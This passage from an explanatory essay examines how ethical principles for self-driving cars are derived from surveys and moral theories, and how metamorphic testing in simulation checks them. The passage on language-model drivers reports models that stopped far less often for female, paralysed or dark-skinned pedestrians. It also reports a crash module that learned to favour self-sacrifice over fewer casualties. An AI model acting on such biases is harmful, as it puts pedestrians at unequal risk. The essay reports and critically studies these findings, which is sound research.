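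If Kirchmair is right about the convention, a tester cannot treat the ban as a shared European commitment, let alone one that holds across cultures. The code is better evidence of what German institutions accept. Bonnefon objects that the commission gave citizens no chance to express their preferences, even where the specialists disagreed.

Experts also cannot simply take their answers from the literature on runaway trolleys, because the philosophers and lawyers who debated such cases were not trying to establish how a fleet of cars should behave. Kirchmair explains that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosophers who made these cases famous, mostly took the right answer in each case for granted. They wanted to explain why it seems acceptable to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but not to push a man off a bridge to stop it. German criminal lawyers invented similar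 cases to decide whether someone should be punished after acting in such a situation.

### Checking preferences against moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to use preferences without simply obeying them. It adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revises either until the two fit together. In the collective version, survey data replace the individual's judgements. A group that might include policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public compares the data with general principles and arrives at a policy.

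The group first screens the data, discarding answers that change with irrelevant wording or a passing mood and checking that respondents understood the question and represent the population. Where it can, it also compares answers with behaviour. In a medical example from Savulescu and colleagues, fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive that diagnosis do.

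Next, the group compares the remaining preferences with several serious moral theories, without trying to establish which theory is correct. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for a policy based on it. The group drops any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is.

Savulescu and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine using three theories:

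| Preference | Utilitarianism (produce the most well-being) | Contractualism (choose without knowing who you will be) | Kantian ethics (respect everyone's equal dignity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save women over men | Rejects: sex makes no reliable difference to well-being | Rejects: you might be either | Rejects |
| Save more lives | Supports | Supports: you are more likely to survive | Opposes swerving into uninvolved people, on the German commission's reading |
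| Save the young | Supports: they have more life ahead | Plausibly supports | Rejects |

The method works well for gender, where all three theories reject a preference. Saving more lives gets fairly broad support, and age remains disputed. Even contractualism is less clear on age than the table suggests, because an experiment on choices made behind this "veil of ignorance" found more complicated preferences.

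There is some reason to distrust the screening. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data fairly robust because no demographic group reversed any of the nine preferences and people answered the same way whether they saw the dilemmas as pictures or text. But answers changed a great deal when Bigman and Gray offered a third option. A good screen should therefore also vary the options that respondents can choose.

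Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. They suggest giving more weight to the theories that better match public opinion, but then the decision again depends partly on the survey. In a later paper, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu says it is still unclear how to decide whether to modify a theory or an intuition when the two conflict.

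### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair try to fill this gap in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which Hölzer reviews in detail. They still compare preferences with theories, but add human rights to decide unclear cases. They argue that human rights should meet little opposition because they express a long-standing international agreement on fundamental values, reached through a long and difficult social process.

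Their main example is age:

1. **Preferences.** The Moral Machine found a strong preference for saving the young, but 61.1% of the people in Bigman and Gray's second study chose to ignore age. Public opinion is unclear.
2. **Theories.** Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features. Utilitarianism favours the young, who on average have more well-being ahead of them. The theories are divided as well.
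3. **Human rights.** The right to equality includes a ban on discrimination, which covers age in most jurisdictions. This tips the balance towards ignoring age.

In the newer study by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 59% of answers favoured the child, which makes the first step harder to defend. The verdict would probably stay the same, because opinion is still divided and human rights would still decide the case. But if 90% of people favoured the child, it is hard to tell whether the case would still count as unclear or whether the preference would decide it.

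Hölzer raises the related objection that Paulo and Kirchmair say little about how to balance preferences and theories. In Rawls's method each side can correct the other, whereas their version may only add up the support on each side. Hölzer also doubts that human rights add a new moral consideration, because Kantian ethics already prohibits discrimination. If the right to equality rests on the same idea, the method breaks the tie by counting that idea twice. Paulo and Kirchmair could answer that states have committed themselves to human rights but not to Kant's ethics. That answer supports the rule's legitimacy more than its truth. Hölzer adds that the tie-breaker can fail to select one policy when several fit both the theories and the preferences and none violates human rights.

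By this route, Paulo and Kirchmair reach a set of rules that largely overlaps with the four principles of Tang and colleagues:

| Paulo and Kirchmair | Closest principle in Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Reduce risk (the overarching rule) | Low casualties, in part |
| Give priority to humans | Human life before animal life |
| Disregard personal characteristics | Equal treatment |
| Save the greatest number | Low casualties |
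| Respect traffic rules | Obedience to traffic rules, in part |
| Limit active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible | None |

The overlap with Paulo and Kirchmair's list gives some support to Tang and colleagues' list, since Paulo and Kirchmair explain how they derive their rules from the evidence. But it isn't independent confirmation, because both lists draw on the Moral Machine and both take equal treatment from other sources.

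The two rules on traffic law look similar but may have different purposes. Tang and colleagues want the car to consider whether a pedestrian obeyed the law. Hölzer says that Paulo and Kirchmair don't discuss the public preference for sparing people who follow the rules, so their rule may be about respecting traffic law in general rather than about whose life to protect.

The rule against interference has no counterpart among the four principles. Those principles leave the case of two pedestrians and two passengers undecided, but a car that avoids interfering would continue straight and hit the pedestrians. With three pedestrians, the rule would conflict with saving the greatest number. Paulo and Kirchmair put risk reduction above the other rules, but that ranking does not determine how much extra risk would justify a swerve.

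Hölzer's other main objection is that the surveys assume a car can identify a person's age, gender or status, which current systems cannot do reliably. He thinks policymakers should use studies with scenarios that real cars could face. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate and says the views are his own. His objection weakens any proposal to favour the young or the rich, since a car would need to recognise them. It is less of a problem for equal treatment because, as Bigman and Gray point out, a car can treat people equally simply by failing to detect such features.

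### Judgements of ordinary driving

Some researchers avoid unrealistic dilemmas by asking people to judge everyday driving. They use the agent-deed-consequence model, which divides a moral judgement into three parts: the agent's character and intentions, the action, and its result. A driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital is a positive agent, and a drunk driver is a negative one. The deed is good if it complies with the traffic rules, and the consequence is bad if there is a collision. Researchers can vary each part separately to see how much the judgement changes.

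*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) was the first such study of road traffic. The researchers gave written scenarios to 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy and asked how morally acceptable the driver's behaviour was. All three parts affected the answers. The researchers had tentatively expected the deed to matter most. They also measured whether each participant generally leaned towards rules, consequences or character in ethics, and found that this did not change how much weight the participant gave each part.

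*Goodness behind a wheel*, by Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), reports two further studies. The first had a final sample of 457 professional ethicists, recruited from those who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. About half read the scenarios and the others watched computer-generated videos. Each participant saw one combination of good or bad driver, rule-following or rule-breaking, and collision or no collision. The second study used participants without expert training and a more immersive, 360-degree simulation. The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect. The effects of following the rules and of causing a collision were less reliable, and the format had mixed effects on the results. The ethicists again tended to agree despite favouring different theories.

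This agreement could help with the problem that Savulescu and colleagues left open. If people with different moral theories judge ordinary driving alike, a programmer may not need to choose between the theories. Cecchini and colleagues take the agreement as support for basing a car's decisions on shared judgements. But ethicists who agree about a case may not be applying their theories to it. A utilitarian who condemns a drunk driver may be reacting to the drunkenness, as anyone else would, without calculating the consequences.

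In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025), the philosopher Veljko Dubljević, who worked on all these studies, says that the aim is to collect data for training self-driving cars. The data show which behaviour people find acceptable, so they too leave open whether that behaviour is justified. They also concern human drivers, and the most influential factor, the driver's character, has no obvious equivalent in a car, although Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may read something like character into how a car accelerates, brakes and interacts with others.

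Of the four principles, the studies are most relevant to the one on traffic rules, but they measure how people judge a driver who breaks a rule, not whether a pedestrian who breaks one should get less protection. The scenarios were deliberately low-stakes, so they leave out choices between people and animals or between larger and smaller groups. Tang and colleagues rely on the Moral Machine for those choices.

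## How a principle becomes a test in simulation

Metamorphic relations also work for much simpler programs than a self-driving car. Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If 12 towns all have direct roads to one another, there are nearly 10 million possible routes between any two of them, so nobody can check the program's answer by hand. But a detour can never be shorter than the shortest route. If g(A, B) is the shortest distance from A to B, then for any third town C:

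g(A, C) + g(C, B) ≥ g(A, B)

The tester first asks the program for the shortest distance from A to B, which is the source test case. The follow-up cases are A to C and C to B. Suppose the answers are 50 km, 20 km and 25 km. The trip through C is then 45 km, which is less than the supposed minimum of 50 km, so the tester can tell that at least one of the three answers is wrong without knowing any of the true distances.

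Passing proves much less, because a program that answers "5 km" to every question also satisfies the relation (5 + 5 is more than 5). Similarly, a car that ignores all pedestrians would pass a test of whether it treats them equally.

One relation that Liu and colleagues list for driving is that adding rain to a picture of the road should hardly change the steering angle. Testing this requires a threshold for how much change is allowed. Liu and colleagues tested a steering model called Chauffeur on 75 new relations about vehicles, weather and road conditions. On average, 37.8% of the comparisons counted as violations at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2, although the steering model was the same. Anyone who tests a moral principle and reports a violation rate therefore also has to report the threshold for counting two drives as different.

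### The framework step by step

Tang and colleagues treat the driving system as a function that takes a scene and returns a trace, which is a record of the resulting drive. Their framework works as follows:

1. It picks source scenarios from an existing pool.
2. It makes a follow-up version of each by changing a pedestrian's personal attributes, the type of character (human or animal), the number of people in each lane, or whether the pedestrians are obeying the traffic rules.
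3. It runs both versions in a simulator.
4. It checks the traces against the moral metamorphic relation for the principle in question.
5. If the relation fails, it stores the scenarios as "immoral-revealing test cases". If the relation holds, it uses the results to guide further mutations.

Tang and colleagues don't explain how the results guide the next mutation. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do it. Their tool looks for situations in which a software update has changed how badly a driving system violates a relation. It evolves two populations, one of source scenes and one of changes to apply to them, such as adding a pedestrian. It runs combinations of the two, scores the results, and recombines the most successful ones to produce the next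 generation. It deducts points from scenes that differ too much from recorded driving. Someone testing a moral principle could use the same kind of search but score each combination by how differently the car treats the two people.

Tang and colleagues extend an existing scenario language, SCENEST, to describe scenes. Their published example records the map, the model and starting position of the ego vehicle (the car under test), and a body model, a position and apparently a walking speed for each of two pedestrians. It has no separate entry for gender, so the tester sets gender by choosing a body model, in this case "Presley" for the male pedestrian and "Pamela" for the female one. Swapping the body models also changes anything else that differs between them, such as build or clothing. The pedestrians' speeds also differ in the example, at 1.0 and 0.8, so a tester who wanted to isolate gender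 would have to make them equal.

### Relations and ordinary assertions

Yousefizadeh and colleagues define a common kind of metamorphic relation like this:

ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here *ir* is a relation between two inputs, and *or* is a relation between the outputs that the system *f* produces from them. The equal-treatment formula has this form because it compares the car's behaviour in two scenes.

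The other three formulas each mention only one scene. The formula for casualties applies to any scene with fewer people in lane 1 than in lane 2, and limits the casualties to the number of people in lane 1. A tester can check this with a single run. The formulas for animals and for traffic rules compare the probabilities of hitting each party, which takes repeated runs of the same scene. As written, these three formulas are closer to ordinary assertions, which are statements that must be true of a program's output, than to relations between runs.

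Metamorphic testing is supposed to spare the tester from deciding which outcome is right. The equal-treatment relation does this, since the car may swerve or go straight as long as it is consistent. The casualties formula does not, because it treats favouring the larger group as right. Its oracle is the moral principle, so anyone who rejects the principle can also reject the test's verdict.

Single-scene checks are also easier to pass by luck. Suppose a car always swerves left when it cannot stop. If one person is on the left and two are on the right, it passes the casualties check without counting anybody. The formula is meant to hold for every scene, so the car would fail if somebody swapped the two groups and tested it again, but the formula doesn't specify that second test. A relation between runs would include it by requiring the car to change direction when the groups trade places.

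### What Tang and colleagues tried

Tang and colleagues presented the framework at a workshop in April 2025. They demonstrated it with VIRES VTD, a commercial driving simulator, and its built-in driving system. They say other combinations would work too, such as Baidu's Apollo driving system with the LGSVL simulator.

To force a collision, the researchers started the car at a high speed, such as 100 km/h. A car braking at 9 metres per second squared, the rate police estimated for the Tempe road, needs about 43 metres to stop from that speed, even if it reacts instantly. Whether the crash was unavoidable therefore depends on how far away the pedestrians were. The paper doesn't give the distance, but the project's website, *ads moral testing*, links to the scenario files.

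They describe two cases. In one, the car hit a child in the left lane instead of an adult straight ahead, and in the other it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. They call the first result a clear trend but don't say how many runs it is based on. They give no violation rate for any of the four relations, and they don't describe a case for casualties or traffic rules. The demonstration shows that the method can flag a suspicious drive, but not how often this driving system, or any other, would fail.

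### What a violation shows

Tang and colleagues write that the car "chose" to collide with the pedestrian, but a car with no rule about people or animals could have driven the same way. Its planner may rank one lane above another regardless of who is standing there. Its perception software may have detected one figure later than the other, or missed it. At 100 km/h, the car may also have been unable to follow the path its planner selected.

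The simulator can also be at fault. Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, applied metamorphic testing to simulators and found critical bugs in two, CARLA and one from the carmaker NIO. Zhang also uses tentative relations, which may be violated simply because the tester has misunderstood the system. For instance, a tester might assume that a simulator's built-in driver can handle an emergency at 100 km/h when its developers never designed it to.

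The child is in danger whether the detector or the planner is at fault, but the repair depends on which one it is. New planning rules won't help a car that fails to detect children. The cause also determines whether there is any unequal treatment. If the car always swerves left, it would have hit an adult standing in the same place.

A few extra runs and checks would separate most of these explanations:

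| Control | Result that would point to another cause |
|---|---|
| Repeat the scene unchanged | The outcome varies between runs, so one violation may be chance |
| Remove everyone from the crossing | The car takes the same path, so the people did not influence it |
| Swap the positions of the two figures | The car hits whoever is on the left, so it has a lane preference |
| Give the planner the true position and type of each figure | The difference disappears, so the fault is in detection |
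| Have a scripted driver attempt the other manoeuvre | The same person is hit, so the car had no real alternative |
| Give both figures the same build, clothing and speed | The difference disappears, so age or gender was not the cause |
| Repeat the test in another simulator | The difference disappears, so the first simulator may be at fault |

Tang and colleagues leave this kind of analysis for later work. Software can do part of it, given enough recorded runs. Yousefizadeh and colleagues use an algorithm called RuleFit, which combines decision trees with a linear model to find short if-then rules that predict where violations occur. If the rules it found for the child case included lane position but never age, the tester would have good reason to suspect a lane preference.

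*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a software module trained to take over when braking cannot prevent a crash and to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The module was supposed to minimise pedestrian casualties, and it learned partly from two people who compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. It chose the casualty-minimising action in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. A simple control, always swerving left, would have been correct in half of the full set of scenarios.

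To find out why, the researchers trained a second version whose correct answer was always to stay on course. It learned this reliably, so the training software was working. They then removed the human feedback from the first version, and its accuracy improved substantially. The two raters had tended to reward self-sacrifice even when another action would have caused fewer casualties, and the module had learned to do the same in about half of the scenarios. From the failures alone, the researchers could have told that the module broke its rule, but not that it had learned a different one. Two raters are far too few to show what people in general prefer.

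### Oracles built from ethical theories

Tang and colleagues fix their principles before testing starts. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues (2023), in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, instead propose a framework that can work with different ethical theories. It compares what the system did with the ideal behaviour under the chosen theory, and the system passes if the gap is small enough. For a duty-based theory, the test is:

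Obj(ideal action) − Obj(actual action) ≤ ε

Obj gives each action a value and ε is the largest gap that the tester will tolerate. In their example, a self-driving car has to deal with an approaching ambulance. It has three duties, and breaking each one has a value: −1 for failing to give way to the ambulance, −0.5 for damaging another car and −2 for hitting a person. Suppose the car blocks the ambulance in two different situations:

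| Situation | Value of giving way | Value of blocking | Gap | Verdict on blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way would damage another car | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Fail |
| Giving way would hit a person | −2 | −1 | 0 | Pass |

The car does the same thing both times but fails only in the first situation, because a better action was available there. If the tolerance ε were 0.5 or more, the car would pass in both situations. Akintunde and colleagues call the values a rough indication of how important the duties are, and say that realistic cases often need a more complex scale.

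In a consequence-based theory, the values depend on what happens to everyone involved. The duty-based version gives −1 to blocking any ambulance, but a consequence-based version could penalise the delay heavily if the patient is in cardiac arrest and lightly if they have a broken wrist. With the broken wrist, it might be better to make the ambulance wait than to wreck another car.

The test for virtue ethics compares the car with an exemplary driver, which Akintunde and colleagues call a "robotic saint", and needs no values for outcomes. Developers might build the saint from driving logs, using accidents as examples of what to avoid. Everything the car does must be close to something the saint would do, and everything the saint would do must be close to something the car does. If the saint is built from logs, the result depends heavily on whose driving they record.

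All three templates require more from the tester than Tang and colleagues' relations do, because the tester has to supply either numerical values or a model driver. Akintunde and colleagues accept that a complete model will sometimes be unattainable, and suggest using metamorphic properties in those cases.

The proposal by Akintunde and colleagues also lets people contest the verdicts. After a round of tests, stakeholders review a selection of passes and failures and mark those they disagree with. A learning program adjusts the ethical model to fit, and the process repeats until the stakeholders accept the verdicts, even if the car is still failing. Each stakeholder can end up with a different model, which Akintunde and colleagues intend as a starting point for negotiation. Tang and colleagues have no such step, so a pedestrian advocate and a car owner who disagreed with a verdict would have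 to argue about the principle itself. However, Akintunde and colleagues describe an initial proposal and report no test runs.

### Relations written by language models

Writing relations by hand is slow. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into relations. For example, a rule about stopping at a red light becomes the relation that a car approaching an intersection should slow down when a red light is added. Three language models each propose a relation for every rule, and a checking step selects the most consistent one. Experts in metamorphic testing judged that over 93% of the relations matched their rules.

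The system then finds suitable real driving footage, edits in the red light or other change, and compares a driving model's behavior before and after the edit. Across six driving models and two regions, between 9.1% and 27.8% of the follow-up cases violated a relation. The comparison works only if the edit makes the intended change and no other important one. Fewer than half of the generated follow-up cases passed the validity checks.

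Liang and colleagues also asked 15 licensed drivers whether the car's reaction was reasonable in 118 pairs of videos. The drivers' judgements matched the relations in 66.2% of cases. In another 14.8%, about a third of all the cases the relations flagged as violations, the drivers saw nothing wrong. In one such case, the system added snow and the car kept its speed, which the drivers thought safe enough. The relations also passed some reactions that the drivers thought unreasonable. In one case, the car satisfied the relation by slowing for a red light, but the drivers expected it to stop.

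These problems arose with traffic rules, which already specify fairly concrete behaviour. The same method would be harder to apply to a moral principle. Its expected reactions are slowing down, turning left, turning right and carrying on as before, and none of these expresses "endanger fewer people". Someone would still have to do the hard part of moral testing, which is working out which reaction the principle requires in each scene.

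### Driving systems built on language models

Some researchers now let language models make the driving decisions. Moral testing then takes much less work, because a tester can describe a scene in words, change one word and compare the answers.

Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, using 3,157 descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They removed anything that identified the pedestrian's gender, then added characteristics such as "female" or "blind" and checked whether the model would still stop. Because only the pedestrian's description changed, this is a metamorphic test of equal treatment, applied to ordinary driving rather than to unavoidable crashes.

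The results varied widely between models. Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of scenes when the description didn't mention gender, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was female and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability category except "paralysed", at 95%. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, though a few differences of around half a percentage point were statistically significant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the others were small models that a car might run on its own computer, so newer and larger models may behave differently.

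Models that work from images are harder to test because it is difficult to find two photographs that differ only in who is crossing. Yoldas and colleagues had each model guess the pedestrian's characteristics, then compared how often it stopped for each group. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as having very dark skin. This is weaker evidence because the photographs also differ in other ways. The researchers could not test GPT-4o this way because it refused to guess people's characteristics. That refusal is a safeguard against discrimination, but it made it harder to check whether the model stopped more often for some groups than for others.

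Equal treatment requires a model to ignore certain facts, but a good driver also has to respond to the relevant ones. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so, using the slow cyclist and double yellow lines that the 18 experts had judged. Three versions of GPT-4.1 received an image and a description of the scene, and each set-up was run 30 times. Without further guidance, all three versions stayed behind the cyclist every time. When the prompt included the experts' 13 categories of reasons, with safety first, the full-size version overtook in 20 of 30 runs. When it also had to reason step by step, it overtook in all 30.

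The researchers then added an oncoming car and varied the details. The model was more likely to overtake when the oncoming car was further away, which makes sense, and less likely to when the passenger was in a hurry, which surprised them. An instruction to keep the explanation short had an even larger effect. In one set-up with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 93% of runs when long explanations were allowed and in none when the explanation had to be short. The length of the explanation has no bearing on whether overtaking is right, so this is a clear failure under metamorphic testing. The 93% is also hard to count as a success, because the experts had recommended overtaking when the opposite lane was empty.

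In the largest of these studies, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 configurations of language models up to 10,000 written dilemmas each, modelled on the Moral Machine survey. The models did not control a car. Takemoto measured how strongly the survey's nine factors influenced each configuration's choices and calculated the distance from the average human answers. Larger models' answers were closer to people's, with the distance falling by about 21% for a tenfold increase in model size.

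Takemoto calls this better alignment, but a tester using the equal-treatment principle would often reach the opposite conclusion. A model with a distance of zero would share the survey respondents' preferences for the young and for people of high status.

Giving a model moral principles doesn't ensure that anyone tests whether it follows them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew ten values, including benevolence, propriety and empathy, from 131 Confucian classics. They used these values to annotate 135 example traffic situations, which a language model consulted as it drove a car on a simulated highway. The car completed 72% to 93% of its runs without a collision, depending on the traffic, and outperformed the competing systems. However, the main measures were collisions, efficiency and lane changes, so the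 car may have become safer without becoming more considerate. A direct test of benevolence might compare how much room the car leaves for a merging driver with and without that value in its examples.

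## Equal treatment of people

Tang and colleagues turn the principle that an ADS should treat people equally into a relation between two scenes:

∀ sᵢ, sⱼ: r(sᵢ) = r(sⱼ) ∧ p(sᵢ) ≠ p(sⱼ) → π(sᵢ) = π(sⱼ)

If two scenes differ only in the protected attributes of the people in them, such as gender, age, skin tone and height, the car must drive identically in both. Let p(s) be the protected attributes in scene s, r(s) the non-protected attributes, such as speed, and π(s) the trace of the drive. Then for any two scenes s and s′ with r(s) = r(s′), π(s) must equal π(s′), even if p(s) and p(s′) differ.

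Testers also use such relations outside driving. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026), which proposes tests for hospital prediction software, treats demographic fairness testing as a special case of metamorphic testing in which the output must stay the same when a protected attribute changes. But another of its relations requires the predicted risk of dying in hospital to rise when the patient is ten years older. Age is a legitimate input there, so whether an attribute deserves protection depends on the task. The driving formula takes the list of protected attributes as given.

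### Individuals and groups

The relation sets a standard of individual fairness, because it compares how the car treats one person with how it would treat another in the same place. Studies of pedestrian detection usually measure group fairness instead. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, for example, compares miss rates, the share of each group that a detector fails to find:

gap = miss rate(children) − miss rate(adults)

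A car can meet either standard and fail the other. In an invented example, a tester stages 100 scenes, each once with a man crossing and once with a woman. The car stops for both in 80 scenes, only for the man in ten and only for the woman in another ten. It stops for 90% of the men and 90% of the women, so it treats the groups equally, but it breaks the individual relation in the 20 scenes where it stops for only one of them.

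In the second case, a pedestrian's gender has no effect on whether the car detects them. The car misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. In one town, 60% of the women it encounters are out at night, perhaps because they work late shifts, compared with 20% of the men. The car therefore misses 14% of the women and 8% of the men. It passes the individual test, because swapping a pedestrian's gender in a scene would not change the result, and the fault does lie in its night vision. But the women in that town are still in more danger than the men, and a regulator who looked only at swapped pairs of scenes would not find this out.

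### When two drives count as the same

Requiring exactly identical results is too strict for most simulators, because two runs of the same scene can differ. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between CARLA simulator runs with identical starting conditions. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin reran a benchmark of 220 short CARLA scenarios without changing the scenarios or the driving system, and 43.6% of the scenarios produced different verdicts from one run to another. "No collisions with other vehicles" was among the requirements most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they found only three such scenarios in 1,000. A CARLA test that requires identical results could find "unequal treatment" even when the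 same pedestrian appears in both runs.

The obvious repair is a tolerance:

r(sᵢ) = r(sⱼ) ∧ p(sᵢ) ≠ p(sⱼ) → d(π(sᵢ), π(sⱼ)) ≤ ε

The function d measures how much the two drives differ, for instance by the largest distance between the car's positions at the same moment in each drive. To set ε, the tester can run an unchanged scene many times and measure how much the drives vary.

This works until a tiny difference tips the car into another manoeuvre. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, describe a scenario that they ran 20 times with the Apollo driving system. In 16 runs the car avoided a collision by stopping well behind a vehicle waiting at a red light. In the others it pulled up alongside, then cut across and hit it. No sensible ε would treat those drives as the same. Unavoidable collisions are likely to have this character, since the car ends up hitting one party or the other.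 For them it makes more sense to compare probabilities:

|P(O | sᵢ) − P(O | sⱼ)| ≤ δ

O is an outcome, such as hitting the pedestrian, and δ is the largest difference the tester will accept. Estimating the two probabilities takes many runs.

Requiring identical output may still work as a test for the car's planning module. Huai and colleagues found that Apollo's planning module always produces the same output from the same input, and that the variation comes from the timing of messages from other modules. Their tool reconstructs the planner's inputs from a recorded drive and replays them. A tester could change the pedestrian in the replay and require the planned path to stay the same. However, the inputs are the route, the car's location, the traffic lights and the predicted movements of obstacles, so a pedestrian's gender could affect the planner only by changing one of these. Passing the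 test would not show whether the detector sees men and women equally well.

### Height, speed and extra care

Height is difficult to test as a protected attribute because it also affects what a car's sensors receive. A car shouldn't protect tall people more, but a short person fills fewer pixels and is more easily hidden by a parked car. If the car brakes later for a short person because it detected them later, it violates the test relation requiring the same behavior regardless of height, even though nothing in its software ranks people by height.

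Taking height off the list of protected attributes would be worse, because non-protected attributes have to match in both scenes. Testers could then compare children only with adults of the same height, so the formula would require nothing for most children.

Wheelchair users raise a similar problem. Tang and colleagues don't name disability in their examples, though the German ban on distinctions by personal features covers physical constitution. If a tester compares a wheelchair user with someone on foot who crosses at the same speed, the test shows whether the car reacts to the wheelchair. If their speeds differ, the scenes no longer match in r, and the formula places no requirement on the car. But a car that expects everyone to move at walking pace could endanger the wheelchair user. It would be sensible to test with matched speeds, to isolate the effect of the wheelchair, and with realistic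 speeds, to measure the whole disadvantage.

The relation also forbids differences that help people. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a controller that estimates whether a pedestrian is a child, an adult or a senior. It multiplies its braking distances by 1.4 for children, who behave less predictably, and by 1.2 for seniors, who tend to walk more slowly. Heavy braking begins 13.1 metres from a child but 9.35 metres from an adult. In simulation, conflicts fell from 10 to 4 for children and from 11 to 5 for seniors, compared with a version that used the same distances for everyone. These counts are small, but the idea is reasonable. A car that followed it would fail the equal-treatment test whenever a tester swapped a child for an adult at a distance where the car brakes differently for the two.

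A one-sided relation would allow this kind of care:

P(hit | child) ≤ P(hit | adult) + δ

Under a one-sided rule, the car must protect a child at least as well as an adult in the same position, and may protect the child better. This would also let a car swerve into an adult to spare a child, which the German rule prohibits. Braking early for a child delays the passengers a little, while swerving may kill the adult. The one-sided rule therefore seems right when the car can avoid a crash altogether, and a two-sided rule, which requires equal protection, seems right when the car must hit someone.

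A car could take extra care by leaving more room around anyone who is small, slow or partly hidden. It would not need to guess anyone's age, which Hölzer says current systems cannot do reliably. Short adults would also benefit.

### The child in the left lane

In Tang and colleagues' demonstration, the car tended to hit a girl in the left lane rather than a woman straight ahead, which they interpret as giving priority to the adult. But the girl and the woman differed in lane as well as age, so repeating the same test could not show which difference affected the car's choice.

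The case also has only one scene, with two people in it, while the equal-treatment relation compares two scenes. The case as described therefore doesn't violate the formula.

To separate the effect of age from the effect of lane, a tester needs a second arrangement with the girl ahead and the woman on the left. The counts below are invented and assume 100 versions of the scene, with different distances, speeds and lighting. The tester runs each version once in each arrangement, and the car always hits exactly one person.

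| Invented car | Hits the left lane when the girl is there | Hits the left lane when the woman is there | Times it hits the girl in 200 runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100 | Lane only |
| B | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 180 | Age, or something that goes with it |
| C | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 120 | Mostly lane, partly age |

All three cars look the same in the first arrangement, which is the only one that Tang and colleagues report.

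Car C is the hard one to judge, because a difference of 90 to 70 might be luck. Since each version of the scene appears in both arrangements, the tester can compare the results version by version:

- In 68 versions, the car hit whoever was on the left both times.
- In 8, it hit whoever was ahead both times.
- In 22, it hit the left lane only when the girl was there.
- In 2, it hit the left lane only when the woman was there.

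The first 76 versions give no sign that age matters. The other 24 are mismatches. If age made no difference, they should divide roughly evenly, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 2, in either direction, would be about 1 in 28,000. This calculation is called McNemar's test. With only ten versions and the same hit rates, there might be two mismatches, both against the girl. Two mismatches fall on the same side half the time by chance, so that result would not be evidence that age matters.

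Showing that a car treats people equally takes many runs, so a tester who finds no significant difference after only a handful has not shown that the car is fair. If the 24 mismatches had split 12 to 12, the best estimate of the difference would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would extend almost 10 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 370 versions.

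An even split between mismatches favouring the girl and those favouring the woman would not rule out individual unfairness, since the car might favour the girl in some scenes and the woman in others. To check for this, the tester can run each scene twice without changing it. If about 24 in 100 of those pairs of runs also give different results, random variation in the simulation is enough to explain the mismatches.

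Driving researchers already use paired designs for other purposes. *AETHER* (2026) matches runs by scene and random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's random choices) to compare traffic that replays recorded movements with traffic that reacts to the test car. Over 656 pairs, the rate of collisions that were not the test car's fault fell by 0.28 when traffic could react, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.38. The rate of at-fault collisions rose by 0.04, but that interval included zero. *AETHER* computed the intervals by resampling whole scenes, which matters because repeated runs of one scene are not independent evidence. In a simulator as repeatable as MetaDrive, 100 runs of one scene might be identical.

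Even a convincing result for car C would not show whether the girl's age or her height was the cause, because she is also shorter than the woman. Adding a short woman to the experiment would help. If the car hits her as often as it hits the girl, height is the more likely cause, and the engineers would know to start with the car's detector. The car would fail the relation either way, since age and height are both protected.

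### Whom detectors miss

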